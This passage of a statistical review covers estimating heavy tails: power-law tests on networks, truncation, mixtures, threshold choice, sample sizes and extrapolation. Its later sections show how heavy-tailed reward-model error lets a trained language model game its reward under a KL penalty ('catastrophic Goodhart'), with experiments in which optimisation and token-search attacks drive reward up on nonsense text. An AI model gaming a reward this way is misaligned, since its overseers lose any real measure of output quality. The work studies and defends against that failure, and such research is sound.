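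In *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about 115 networks. They applied three estimators from extreme value theory, including the Hill and moment estimators, and chose the number of observations with an automatic resampling method. They called a list of degrees power-law if all three estimates of ξ exceeded 1/4, and 49% of the undirected networks met this criterion.

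The different samples of networks explain little of the gap in results. Fungal networks made up 28% of Broido and Clauset's collection, and none showed any sign of a power law. Excluding them raised the share of networks in the strongest category only from 4% to 5%, although the share for which a power law was at least plausible rose from 29% to 40%.

The definitions differed much more. Broido and Clauset tested for an exact power law above some threshold. Voitalov and colleagues required only regular variation, which allows the slowly varying factor L to distort the curve over an arbitrarily long range before the power law takes over. They argue that real processes are too noisy to yield pure power laws, so a test for pure ones will find few. They acknowledge that because L can take any shape over any finite range, no finite sample can show whether a distribution is regularly varying, and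 no p-value is possible. They cite a network growth model whose degree distribution is not regularly varying, but whose departure from a power law would be undetectable until the network had about 10^17 nodes.

The strict test can reject a distribution that converges only slowly to a true power-law tail. The looser rule doesn't compare the power law with a log-normal, and a wide log-normal could probably pass it, because its local shape parameter stays above 1/4 far into the tail. Voitalov and colleagues describe the 1/4 threshold as arbitrary.

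Holme (2019), in the commentary *Rare and everywhere*, traces the dispute over scale-free networks to two definitions. Some researchers mean a property that a growing network approaches as its size goes to infinity, while others mean a property of the finite network in the data. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) takes a third approach, borrowed from the physics of critical phenomena. It compares random subsets of different sizes from the same network to test whether their distributions change with size as a power law requires. Many networks passed this test. But to estimate a loss ten times larger than any on record, a forecaster needs to know the shape of the tail between the record and that loss, which neither a good fit to the existing data nor a theorem about infinitely large networks provides.

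### Faults in the data

Truncation is a common reason that tail fits mislead even careful analysts. Suppose severity follows a power law with α = 1 starting at 1, but no value can exceed 100. The true ξ is −1, because the distribution ends at a limit, and the mean is about 4.7. Yet the Hill estimate of ξ averages 0.95 over the whole sample and 0.76 over the largest tenth, which suggests a tail with an infinite or barely finite mean. The limit becomes obvious only in the largest hundredth, where the estimate drops to 0.30.

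A gradual cut-off is harder to see. Voitalov and colleagues simulated a power law with α = 1 multiplied by an exponential decay that sets in around 500. Its true ξ is 0, but samples of fewer than about 500 values look like a power law with ξ = 1. Conversely, the last few points of a sample from a pure power law can bend downwards by chance, which looks like a limit. A power law with a cut-off beat the pure power law in 56% of the networks in Broido and Clauset's collection. Records can also lack small values, as AI incident databases do when nobody reports minor failures.

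A mixture of light-tailed populations can look like a power law. Suppose 90% of failures have exponentially distributed severities with mean 1, 9% come from a second exponential source with mean 10, and 1% from a third with mean 100. The probabilities of exceeding 1, 10 and 100 are 0.42, 0.042 and 0.0037. This roughly tenfold drop for each tenfold rise in severity looks like a power law with α = 1, which has an infinite mean. Extrapolating to 1,000 gives a probability of about 1 in 2,700, but the true probability is about 1 in 2.2 million, and the true mean is 2.8. Fitting each source separately would show that all three have light tails.

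A mixture can also hide a heavy tail. Voitalov and colleagues built a distribution that is uniform between 1 and 2 except for one value in 5,000, which comes from a power law with α = 1. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no value from the power law, and tail estimates from it will usually imply that the distribution has an upper limit.

The formulas so far assume independent observations. When **observations depend on each other**, the sample holds less information than its size suggests. Suppose a log contains 100 distinct failures above the threshold, each recorded five times because users repeated the same prompt. The Hill estimate does not change, but its standard error, ξ/√k, is computed with k = 500 instead of 100. For ξ = 0.67, the analyst reports an error of 0.03 when the real one is 0.067. The goodness-of-fit test will also usually reject a true power law, because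 the gap D is as large as 100 observations would produce, roughly 2.2 times what the artificial samples of 500 show. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* warns of similar false rejections when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated.

**Rounding** matters most for counts, such as deaths per incident. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a discrete power law with α = 1.5 starting at 1. The Hill formula, which assumes continuous data, returned 3.46. About three-quarters of the values in that distribution are exactly 1, and their logarithms are zero, which makes the average logarithm far too small and the estimate too high. The maximum likelihood formula for whole numbers returned 1.49. For counts above a threshold of about 6, subtracting one-half from the threshold in the Hill formula reduces the error to about 1%. Without that correction, the threshold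 has to be near 100 for the same accuracy, and few records of deaths have many entries above 100.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answer

The estimate depends on the threshold, so a researcher who is free to choose the threshold can often change the conclusion. *Self-organization in Slovenian public spending* applied the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure to the public money that each of 105,086 companies received. The power law failed with all the companies (p < 0.0001) and with the 20,000 largest, but passed with the 15,000 largest (p = 0.60). The procedure does not determine which of these samples to use, and a paper that reported only the third would look convincing.

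Automated searches can also mislead when they may choose both ends of the range, because nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. *Analysis of Power Laws, Shape Collapses, and Neural Complexity* ran such a search on simulated data and found power-law segments in exponential and log-normal samples as well as in real power laws. Many of those samples were closer to the fitted segment than to the distribution that had generated them.

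Supporters of the log-normal can also choose a cut-off that suits their model. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* studied citations to physics papers and defined the tail as papers with at least 20 citations, because 20 was the lowest cut-off at which the log-normal gave a plausible fit. Broido and Clauset's comparisons are biased toward the power law, as they acknowledge, because they fit every rival distribution to the tail that best suited the power law.

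Clauset and colleagues' test accounts for the search for a threshold, because it repeats that search in every artificial data set. It can't account for choices the analyst makes outside the program, such as trying several samples, dropping an awkward category or restarting with another severity score. The defence is to fix the rule for the threshold before looking at the estimates, then publish the estimates at every threshold so that readers can see how much the answer depends on it. Zhou found tail fits to language model evaluations fragile in much the same way.

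### The index belongs to the scale

Even if none of the faults above is present and X follows an exact power law, S(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, the index depends on whether the analyst records X, its square or its logarithm. Squaring X halves α, because X² exceeds x when X exceeds √x, which has probability x^(−α/2). The logarithm of X exceeds x with probability e^(−αx), so it has an exponential distribution and, as noted earlier, ξ = 0. The table applies several such transformations to a power law with α = 3.

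| Scale | Probability of exceeding x | ξ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | x^(−3) | 1/3 | Finite mean and variance |
| X² | x^(−3/2) | 2/3 | Infinite variance |
| X³ | x^(−1) | 1 | Infinite mean |
| ln X | e^(−3x) | 0 | All moments finite |
| 1 − 1/X | (1 − x)^3 | −1/3 | Upper limit of 1 |

All five scales rank the failures in the same order. If the numbers only rank failures, the data give no reason to prefer one row over another. A classifier, for example, can express the same judgement as a probability, odds or log-odds. If the odds have a power-law tail, the log-odds have an exponential one and the probability has an upper limit. A score without a natural unit therefore has no natural tail index, and a claim that a model's "badness scores" have α = 2 describes the scoring formula as much as the model.

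Money and deaths do have units, so a tail index for them has a definite meaning. Even for such quantities, the customary scale can hide a power law. Clauset and colleagues analysed California earthquakes by the amplitude of the ground motion, but the magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a power law in amplitude would be exponential in magnitude. The probability that a score exceeds a stated level is safer to report than a tail index, because it stays the same when the score and the level are converted to another scale.

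### Infinite variance in gradient noise

Machine learning researchers have long disputed the tail index of the gradient noise in training. Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters by the gradient of its error on a small random batch of examples. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over all the training data. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) argued that this noise is heavy-tailed and follows an α-stable distribution. The α-stable distributions are the possible limits of rescaled sums of independent, identically distributed variables. The normal distribution is the case α = 2, and all the others have power-law tails with α below 2 and so infinite variance.

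The claim that gradient noise is α-stable can be tested by changing the batch size. Averaging B independent draws from an α-stable distribution shrinks the noise by a factor of B^(1 − 1/α) and leaves α unchanged. With α = 1.2, a batch 100 times larger would reduce the noise only about 2.2 times, compared with 10 times if the variance were finite. With finite variance, the noise should also look more normal as the batch grows. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up, found that larger batches hardly changed the estimated index and that the noise stayed far from normal, which is consistent with a stable distribution. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) instead reported that the noise was normal once the batch was large enough.

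*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* also objects to the estimation itself. Every α-stable distribution with α below 2 has infinite variance, so fitting one and getting an estimate below 2 cannot prove that the noise has infinite variance, because the fit already assumes the noise is α-stable. Strictly, the variance must be finite, since a finite training set allows only finitely many batches (reward model scores are light-tailed for a similar reason). A claim of infinite variance can only mean that the noise is effectively heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

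*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) checked that range in its experiments with four diagnostics, including Hill plots and mean-excess plots. All four pointed to light tails, lighter than those of a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 or even 10.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each test pooled. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) argues that earlier tests examined the stochastic gradient across the network's parameters at a single training step, rather than the noise caused by random batches. In separate tests of the two, the values across parameters had power-law tails, while the noise across repeated batches was often close to normal. Parameters differ widely in how strongly their gradients vary, so pooling them resembles the mixture of three exponentials above, with many more populations. The heavy tail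 across parameters is a real feature of the network, but it does not show that the noise in any one parameter has infinite variance. Because the noise across batches was not always close to normal, some parameters or stages of training may still have heavy-tailed noise.

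## How many observations does a claim about the tail need?

The estimate of ξ has random error even when the tail is a power law and the analyst has fixed the threshold in advance. The size of this error depends on k, the number of exceedances, not directly on the total number of observations n. A test of 10,000 prompts with the threshold at the 99th percentile has a sample size of 100 for estimating ξ.

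### Standard errors

The Hill estimator averages k log ratios, each with standard deviation ξ under a power law, so its standard error is about ξ/√k. For a GPD fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k if ξ is above −1/2, a result Zhou takes from a 1987 paper by Smith. Both estimates are roughly normal for large k, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

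With ξ = 0.67 and 100 exceedances, the Hill estimator has a standard error of 0.07 and the GPD fit has one of 0.17. The GPD fit needs about six times as many exceedances for the same precision because it also estimates the scale. The Hill estimator's smaller error doesn't help decide whether the tail is a power law. Dividing the estimate ξ̂ by its standard error ξ̂/√k always gives √k, so with 100 exceedances, any Hill estimate is ten standard errors above zero, even one computed from exponential data.

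The five losses used earlier gave ξ̂ = 0.81. The standard error is 0.81/√5, or 0.36, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.1 to 1.5, which corresponds to α from 10 down to 0.66. The interval includes tails with an infinite mean and tails light enough that the first nine moments are finite.

But five exceedances are too few for the normal approximation. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, note that for an exact power law, kξ̂/ξ follows a gamma distribution with shape k. This gives an exact interval of 0.39 to 2.5 for the five losses. The interval excludes nearly light tails, but using it is justified only if the losses follow a power law.

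### Three claims and the samples they need

Estimating α to within 10% at 95% confidence by the Hill method takes about 384 tail observations. The relative standard error is 1/√k whatever α is, where k is the number of tail observations used, so k must satisfy 1.96/√k = 0.1. Halving the margin to 5% quadruples k.

Suppose a GPD fit gives ξ̂ = 0.8 and the analyst wants to claim that the mean is finite, which requires ξ below 1. The 95% interval must end before 1, so 1.96 · 1.8/√k can be at most 0.2, and k must be at least about 311. Someone planning a study of a tail whose true ξ is 0.8 would need about 635 exceedances for an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion, because about half of all estimates would land above 0.8. The requirement rises steeply as the estimate approaches 1, reaching about 1,390 exceedances at 0.9.

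Comparing two models takes more data. If each has n exceedances and a similar ξ, the difference between the two GPD estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). A test at the 5% level calls the difference real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δξ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out:

Δξ = (1.96 + 0.84) · (1 + ξ) · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

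n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

At ξ = 0, a difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 exceedances per model, and a difference of 0.20 requires about 393. If 5% of observations exceed the threshold, each exceedance takes 20 observations on average.

| Claim | Exceedances | Total observations at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| α within 10% (Hill) | 384 | 7,700 |
| Finite mean, estimated ξ of 0.8 (GPD) | 311 | 6,200 |
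| Finite mean, estimated ξ of 0.9 (GPD) | 1,390 | 27,700 |
| Two shapes near 0 that differ by 0.20 (GPD) | 393 per group | 7,860 per group |
| Two shapes near 0 that differ by 0.10 (GPD) | 1,570 per group | 31,400 per group |
| Two shapes near 0.8 that differ by 0.10 (GPD) | 5,090 per group | 102,000 per group |

All these counts assume independent observations and a tail that follows the fitted formula exactly.

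The two-group formula also assumes a particular test. Many analysts instead check whether two 95% intervals overlap, which is stricter and needs about 1.7 times as many exceedances for the same power. For a difference of 0.15, it needs about 1,160 per group instead of 698. Zhou simulated pairs of GPD samples with known shapes and required both non-overlapping intervals and an estimated difference above 0.10. When the true difference was 0.15, 79% of the pairs passed with 1,000 exceedances per group and 90% with 1,500. When the true difference was exactly 0.10, the pass rate levelled off near 46%, because about half of the estimated differences fell below that threshold.

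The formula can also be used to check published differences. In a pilot that preceded Zhou's pre-registered study, two conditions with 100 exceedances each gave estimates 0.28 apart. The standard error of that difference is about 0.26, so the gap was consistent with sampling noise. It shrank to 0.009 with fifteen times the data.

### Bias and the slow growth of the best k

Neither standard error includes bias. In the earlier example of S(x) = (1 + x)^(−1.5), the true ξ is 0.667, but the Hill estimate with a 5% threshold averages 0.73. With the 384 exceedances from the table, the estimate of α is therefore within 10% of the truth only about 65% of the time. More data at the same 5% threshold does not remove this bias. A million observations would give 50,000 exceedances and a 95% interval for ξ of 0.72 to 0.73, which excludes the true value.

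For tails of the form c · x^(−α) · (1 + d · x^(−β)), the threshold therefore has to rise as the sample grows. Hall derived the effect on precision in 1982, as Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) recount in *Adaptive tail index estimation*. If |ρ| is the ratio β/α, the best k grows in proportion to n^(2|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)), and the typical error of the Hill estimate shrinks as n^(−|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)). Halving the error then takes 2^(2 + 1/|ρ|) times as many observations. This factor is about 11 for the example above, where |ρ| is 2/3, compared with 4 for an exact power law.

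Boucheron and Thomas measured this effect by drawing 5,000 samples of 10,000 observations from each of several distributions with known tails. For each distribution, they found the k with the smallest typical error. Errors in the table are relative to the true ξ.

| Distribution | True ξ | Best k | Error according to 1/√k | Actual error | Extra data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
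| Lévy | 2 | 3,172 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 8 times |
| Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | 1 | 1,161 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6 times |
| Student's t, 2 degrees | 0.5 | 341 | 5.4% | 6.5% | 8 times |
| Student's t, 4 degrees | 0.25 | 77 | 11% | 16% | 16 times |
| Student's t, 10 degrees | 0.1 | 15 | 26% | 53% | 128 times |

The heaviest tails are the easiest to measure here. For the t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, about 15 of 10,000 observations are useful for estimating the tail index, and the simple formula understates the error by half. This matters for AI evaluations, where it is often unclear whether a tail is slightly heavy or not heavy at all.

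### What can be guaranteed for a finite sample

The formulas above are approximations for large k. Lederer and colleagues prove a bound that holds at any sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|ξ̂ − ξ| ≤ ξ · V(k, δ) + B(k, n, δ)

where V covers the random error and B the bias. V comes from the gamma distribution, so anyone can compute it. Keeping V below 10% with δ = 0.05 takes about 500 exceedances instead of 384, because the bound shares the 5% chance of error between noise and bias.

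B has no such formula. It goes to zero as k/n does, but the theorem does not give the speed, and no theorem could do so for all power-law tails. Boucheron and Thomas point out that for any estimator, any ξ and any schedule for increasing k, some power-law distribution has a bias that shrinks arbitrarily slowly. No sample size is therefore safe for every power-law tail. Error bounds for machine learning methods trained on extreme data have the same gap. Clémençon and Sabourin report that these bounds typically scale as 1/√k and that the analysis often leaves out the bias.

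Adaptive methods try to find a good k from the data alone. Boucheron and Thomas start from a small k and increase it until the new estimate differs from some earlier one by more than random error would explain, since they attribute a difference that large to bias. Their rule needs almost no tuning. On samples of 10,000, its typical error was between 1.4 and 3.6 times the error at the best k, and it usually chose a k that was too large. Carpentier and Kim proved in 2015 that some loss is unavoidable when |ρ| is unknown, because every estimator does worse on some distributions by a factor that grows with ln ln n. That factor is small in practice, about 1.3 for 10,000 observations when |ρ| is 1.

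Lederer and colleagues use a similar rule on a short list of candidate values of k, each about 10% larger than the last. Their guarantee requires only that the tail is regularly varying. It limits the error to about three times the bound for the best k on the list, plus a small correction for searching the list. However, they recommend setting δ to 0.9, because smaller values made the rule stop too late and perform worse. At that setting, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 10%. The method may still estimate well, but the evidence for this comes from their simulations, where it beat two older rules on badly behaved distributions.

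### How much data an average needs

Many users of severity data want the average harm more than ξ. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how slowly an average settles. Let M(n) be the expected absolute deviation of a sum of n observations from its mean. The measure κ is defined by

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

For normal data, κ is 0 and M grows as √n. When κ is 1, M grows in proportion to n, and averaging doesn't help.

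According to Taleb, an average as stable as that of 30 normal observations takes 120 observations from a Student's t-distribution with α = 3, or 543 from a Pareto distribution with α = 3. For a Pareto with α of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth, he says it takes more than a billion more observations than for the normal.

These figures seem too high. They come from the shortcut 30^(1/(1 − κ)), but the definition of κ implies that the typical deviation of an average shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)). The matching sample size is therefore 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)). Taleb's exact expression for M(n) gives 44 observations for the t-distribution, and his tabulated values of κ give about 60 for the Pareto with α = 3. For α = 1.14, the number is between one and two million.

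The corrected figures still support Taleb's main point, that an average of heavy-tailed data can need more observations than an average of normal data even when the variance is finite. The number needed is much larger when the variance is infinite. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average shrinks only as n^(−(1 − 1/α)), so halving it takes 8 times as much data at α = 1.5 and about 280 times as much at α = 1.14. A log-normal has finite variance, but Taleb shows that its κ rises from near 0 towards 1 as its spread increases. In small samples, the average of a wide log-normal can therefore be about as unstable as that of a very heavy power law.

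### Failures that the sample does not contain

The sample-size formulas describe the distribution that produced the observed exceedances. Suppose that one type of failure occurs with probability p in each independent case. The probability that n cases contain none of it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases on average has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test cases and a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000. For a failure with frequency p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one example requires about 3/p cases, which is 30,000 here. If 10,000 cases contain no examples, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 in 10,000, a rate that would produce about 300 failures in a million uses.

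Suppose ordinary failures have exponentially distributed severities with mean 1, and one case in 10,000 is of another type, with severities that start at 50 and follow a power law with α = 1. A test of 10,000 cases with a threshold at the top 5% has 500 exceedances, more than the 311 and 384 that two of the claims in the table need. If the sample contains no cases of the rare type, the GPD fit gives ξ close to 0 with a standard error of 0.045, and the diagnostic plots look good. The fit describes ordinary failures correctly, but it puts the probability of a severity above 100 at about 1 in 10^43. The true probability is 1 in 20,000, and the true mean is infinite.

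The limit theorems still hold for this mixture, but only above thresholds where the rare type dominates. Here those are severities above about 9, while the 5% threshold is at 3. Raising the threshold in the same sample would not help, because the sample lacks the observations that would reveal the rare type. Even one or two examples would show only that the type exists. Estimating its α to within 10% would take 384 examples, which means sampling about 3.8 million cases. Deliberately searching for the rare type can find examples sooner, but its frequency p must then be estimated from another source.

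### Extrapolating beyond the data

Boucheron and Thomas describe the basic task of extreme value analysis as inference about regions that the sample does not reach, and the main obstacle as the estimation of ξ. Weissman's formula for the level that one case in N exceeds, u · (N · k/n)^ξ̂, shows why. It multiplies any error in ξ̂ by ln(N · k/n) and then exponentiates the result. The 95% interval for the level therefore runs from the estimate divided by

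(N · k/n)^(1.96 · ξ/√k)

to the estimate multiplied by it, if we neglect the small error in u.

The estimated one-in-a-thousand loss, based on the five losses out of 100 cases, was about 470. Putting the ends of the exact interval for ξ into Weissman's formula gives a range from about 90 to 330,000.

A sample that meets the 384-exceedance requirement gives a much narrower 95% interval. With ξ = 0.67 and 7,700 observations, the interval extends by the following factors in each direction.

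| Level forecast | Hill and Weissman | GPD fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,700 (edge of the sample) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 in a million | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.3 | 14 |

The GPD column accounts for the fact that errors in σ and ξ partly cancel. Precision improves slowly with sample size, because at a fixed distance beyond the data, ten times as many observations divide the logarithm of each factor by about three.

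Bias also grows with the distance of extrapolation. For S(x) = (1 + x)^(−1.5), the Hill estimate at a 5% threshold is 0.73, which overestimates the one-in-a-million level by a factor of about 1.7 and the one-in-a-billion level by a factor of about 2.5, however large the sample.

The interval also depends on ξ staying constant beyond the data, which is not true of a log-normal tail. For a log-normal with a standard deviation of 2 in the logarithm, the local shape parameter is about 0.62 at the one-in-a-hundred level and falls further into the tail. An analyst with unlimited data around that level would know the local shape and scale exactly, with zero standard error. The extrapolated one-in-a-million level would still be about 3 times too high, and the one-in-a-billion level about 17 times too high.

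## Are the errors of language models and reward models heavy-tailed?

Developers train most chat models partly against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score outputs. The score never matches exactly what people want. Kwa and colleagues write it as U = V + X, where U is the reward, V is the true value of an output and X is the error. To keep a model from chasing the error, developers usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model:

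KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to output x. Keeping the trained model close to the original is meant to limit how much it can exploit the error. Whether this works depends partly on the tail of X.

### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

The theorem uses "heavy-tailed" in the broad sense, which implies that −ln S(t) becomes negligible compared with t as t grows, and the proof uses this property.

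Take the distribution of reward under the original model and shift it so that its mean is 0. Pick a constant c and a high reward level t. Now raise the total probability of all outputs with reward above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The favoured outputs are rare, but each has a reward above t, so together they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is close to

(c/t) · ln((c/t)/S(t))

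which for t above c is less than (c/t) · (−ln S(t)). With a heavy tail, that bound goes to zero as t grows. The average reward therefore rises by c, for any c we like, at almost no cost. The table gives the cost of raising the average reward by about 10 or more.

| Reward under the original model | KL cost with t = 1,000 | KL cost with t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
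| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 0.21 | 0.0009 |
| Stretched exponential, S(x) = e^(−√x) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

The log-normal and the stretched exponential both have ξ = 0, but the penalty fails for them as it does for the power law.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V is light-tailed under the original model, a small KL divergence from that model allows only a small change in V's average. As the divergence goes to zero, the reward can grow without limit while V ends up no better than where it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any reweighting of finished texts corresponds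 to some choice of next-token probabilities.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They tested this by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, with a target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was readable but used "the" more than usual. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the reward passed 10^9. Capping the rewards would have prevented this.

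### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues show that if the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail without independence, even when neither has a heavy tail. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A reward of 10 then requires either an error about 5 standard deviations out or a true value 10 standard deviations out, and the error is far more likely. As the reward increases, the average true value of outputs with that reward therefore tends to 1, the top of the range in which errors occur. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within that range a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach the same reward, so values close to 1 dominate.

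Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimising hard against a learned reward eventually lowers true quality, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the drop to dependence between error and value, but they allow that the models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails than the open models they examined.

Two later theoretical papers reach different conclusions about how much the tail matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed. When the gap follows a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995 between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and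 constructs a case in which large errors go with small true values, and the true value falls towards zero faster when the error has a lighter tail.

The light-tailed guarantee is stated for any light-tailed error, including the boundary case of exponential error, but its conclusion needs a tail that falls faster than an exponential. Suppose the value V is standard normal and the error X is independent of it and exponential with mean 1. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U = V + X. For β above 1, the average value is 1/β and the average error is β/(β − 1). At β = 1.01, the average value is 0.99 and the average error is 101. At β = 1 or below, no best policy exists because the penalized reward has no upper limit.

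The same problem appears in a simpler form in best-of-N sampling, where the system generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats this as a competition between the upper reward tails of correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers can dominate the highest rewards even when both tails are normal. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for equally common incorrect answers. Above a reward of 6, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 4,700 to 1, so when N is large enough, the selected answer is almost always wrong.

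*Whether or Where?* (2026) adds that best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs. Exponentiating every reward would turn an exponential tail into a power law without changing which output is selected. The reward's tail index is therefore uninformative by itself for best-of-N, and the useful measurement is how good the top-ranked outputs really are. The scale of the reward does matter when training with a KL penalty, which trades units of reward against units of divergence.

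### What the 2024 tests found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They judged how heavy the tails of the scores were using Hill plots and Q-Q plots against normal and exponential distributions.

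| Reward model | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Heavier than normal; Hill estimate about 0.20 at high rewards; one outlier against the exponential |
| Starling 7B | Written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Approximately normal; Hill plot never levels off |

The estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence for a power law, because the Hill estimator gives about the same value on exponential data and a reward score has no natural zero. Comparing the tail with an exponential is more useful, because the theorem depends on whether the tail is heavier than an exponential. On the text that Llama wrote, the upper tail fell faster than an exponential. That row is the most relevant because the theorem concerns the rewards of the original model's outputs, and in practice the original model is not one that emits random tokens.

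Even so, 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than about 1 in 5,000, and the dangerous policies in the proof rely on much rarer outputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-reward text with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to increase the reward. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence had a reward of about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same KL divergence, a policy could always produce outputs that rank in the top 1 in 600,000 or so of the original model's outputs by reward.

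Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light-tailed error. That is a fair reading for two small reward models from 2023 and 2024, but it does not apply to the larger reward models that developers use now. It also does not exclude rarer exploits in the two small models because, as they point out, the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences.

### Later evidence on reward models

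Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe commonly used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy-tailed rewards, they therefore raised each reward to a power between 6 and 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs but stretches the tail. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched rewards and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Under the KL penalty, the stand-in score first rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. The two scores did not separate as clearly with the original reward.

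A second experiment tested for heavy tails that had not been introduced deliberately. Zhang and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model by training a small model to find token sequences, including nonsense, that the target scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the target's reward kept rising while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The distribution of rewards also developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

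This is good evidence that a trained attacker can reach high-reward nonsense, but poor evidence of a heavy tail in the theorem's sense, for three reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that the average of e^(s · reward) grew faster with s than it would for a normal distribution, but this would also happen with an exponential tail, which is light. The rewards also came from a model under optimisation, while the theorem is about rewards under the original model. Finally, the attack fed the reward model raw token codes without the prompt, which ordinary training does not do.

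Their proposed remedy replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x)

The order-2 measure squares the probability of the favoured outputs, so it penalises concentrating on rare ones much more heavily. In the power-law row of the first table, the order-2 penalty rises from about 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000. In both experiments, penalties of order 2 and above kept the quality score from collapsing.

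The tail index does matter for an order-2 divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, fixing this divergence limits the average reward whenever the reward has finite variance under the original model. A power law with α = 1.5 has infinite variance, and the order-2 divergence of the same manoeuvre goes to zero just as the KL divergence does. Zhang and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes tails no heavier than a stretched exponential, which excludes power laws and log-normals, although the variance argument does cover log-normals.

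### Toxicity scores: a test with rules fixed in advance

In a June 2026 study, Zhou asked whether the shape of the toxicity scores' tail distinguishes between models that otherwise look alike. Four open models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B) each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text. The Detoxify classifier gave each completion a toxicity probability.

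A positive result required two models that matched in average toxicity and in tail value-at-risk (here, the average over the worst tenth of completions) but differed in ξ. Zhou set five checks before the main run.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same average | 95% interval for the difference within ±0.10 on the logit scale |
| Same tail size | 95% interval for the difference in tail value-at-risk within ±0.20 |
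| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Good fit | An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the GPD (p above 0.05) |
| Stable threshold | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points |

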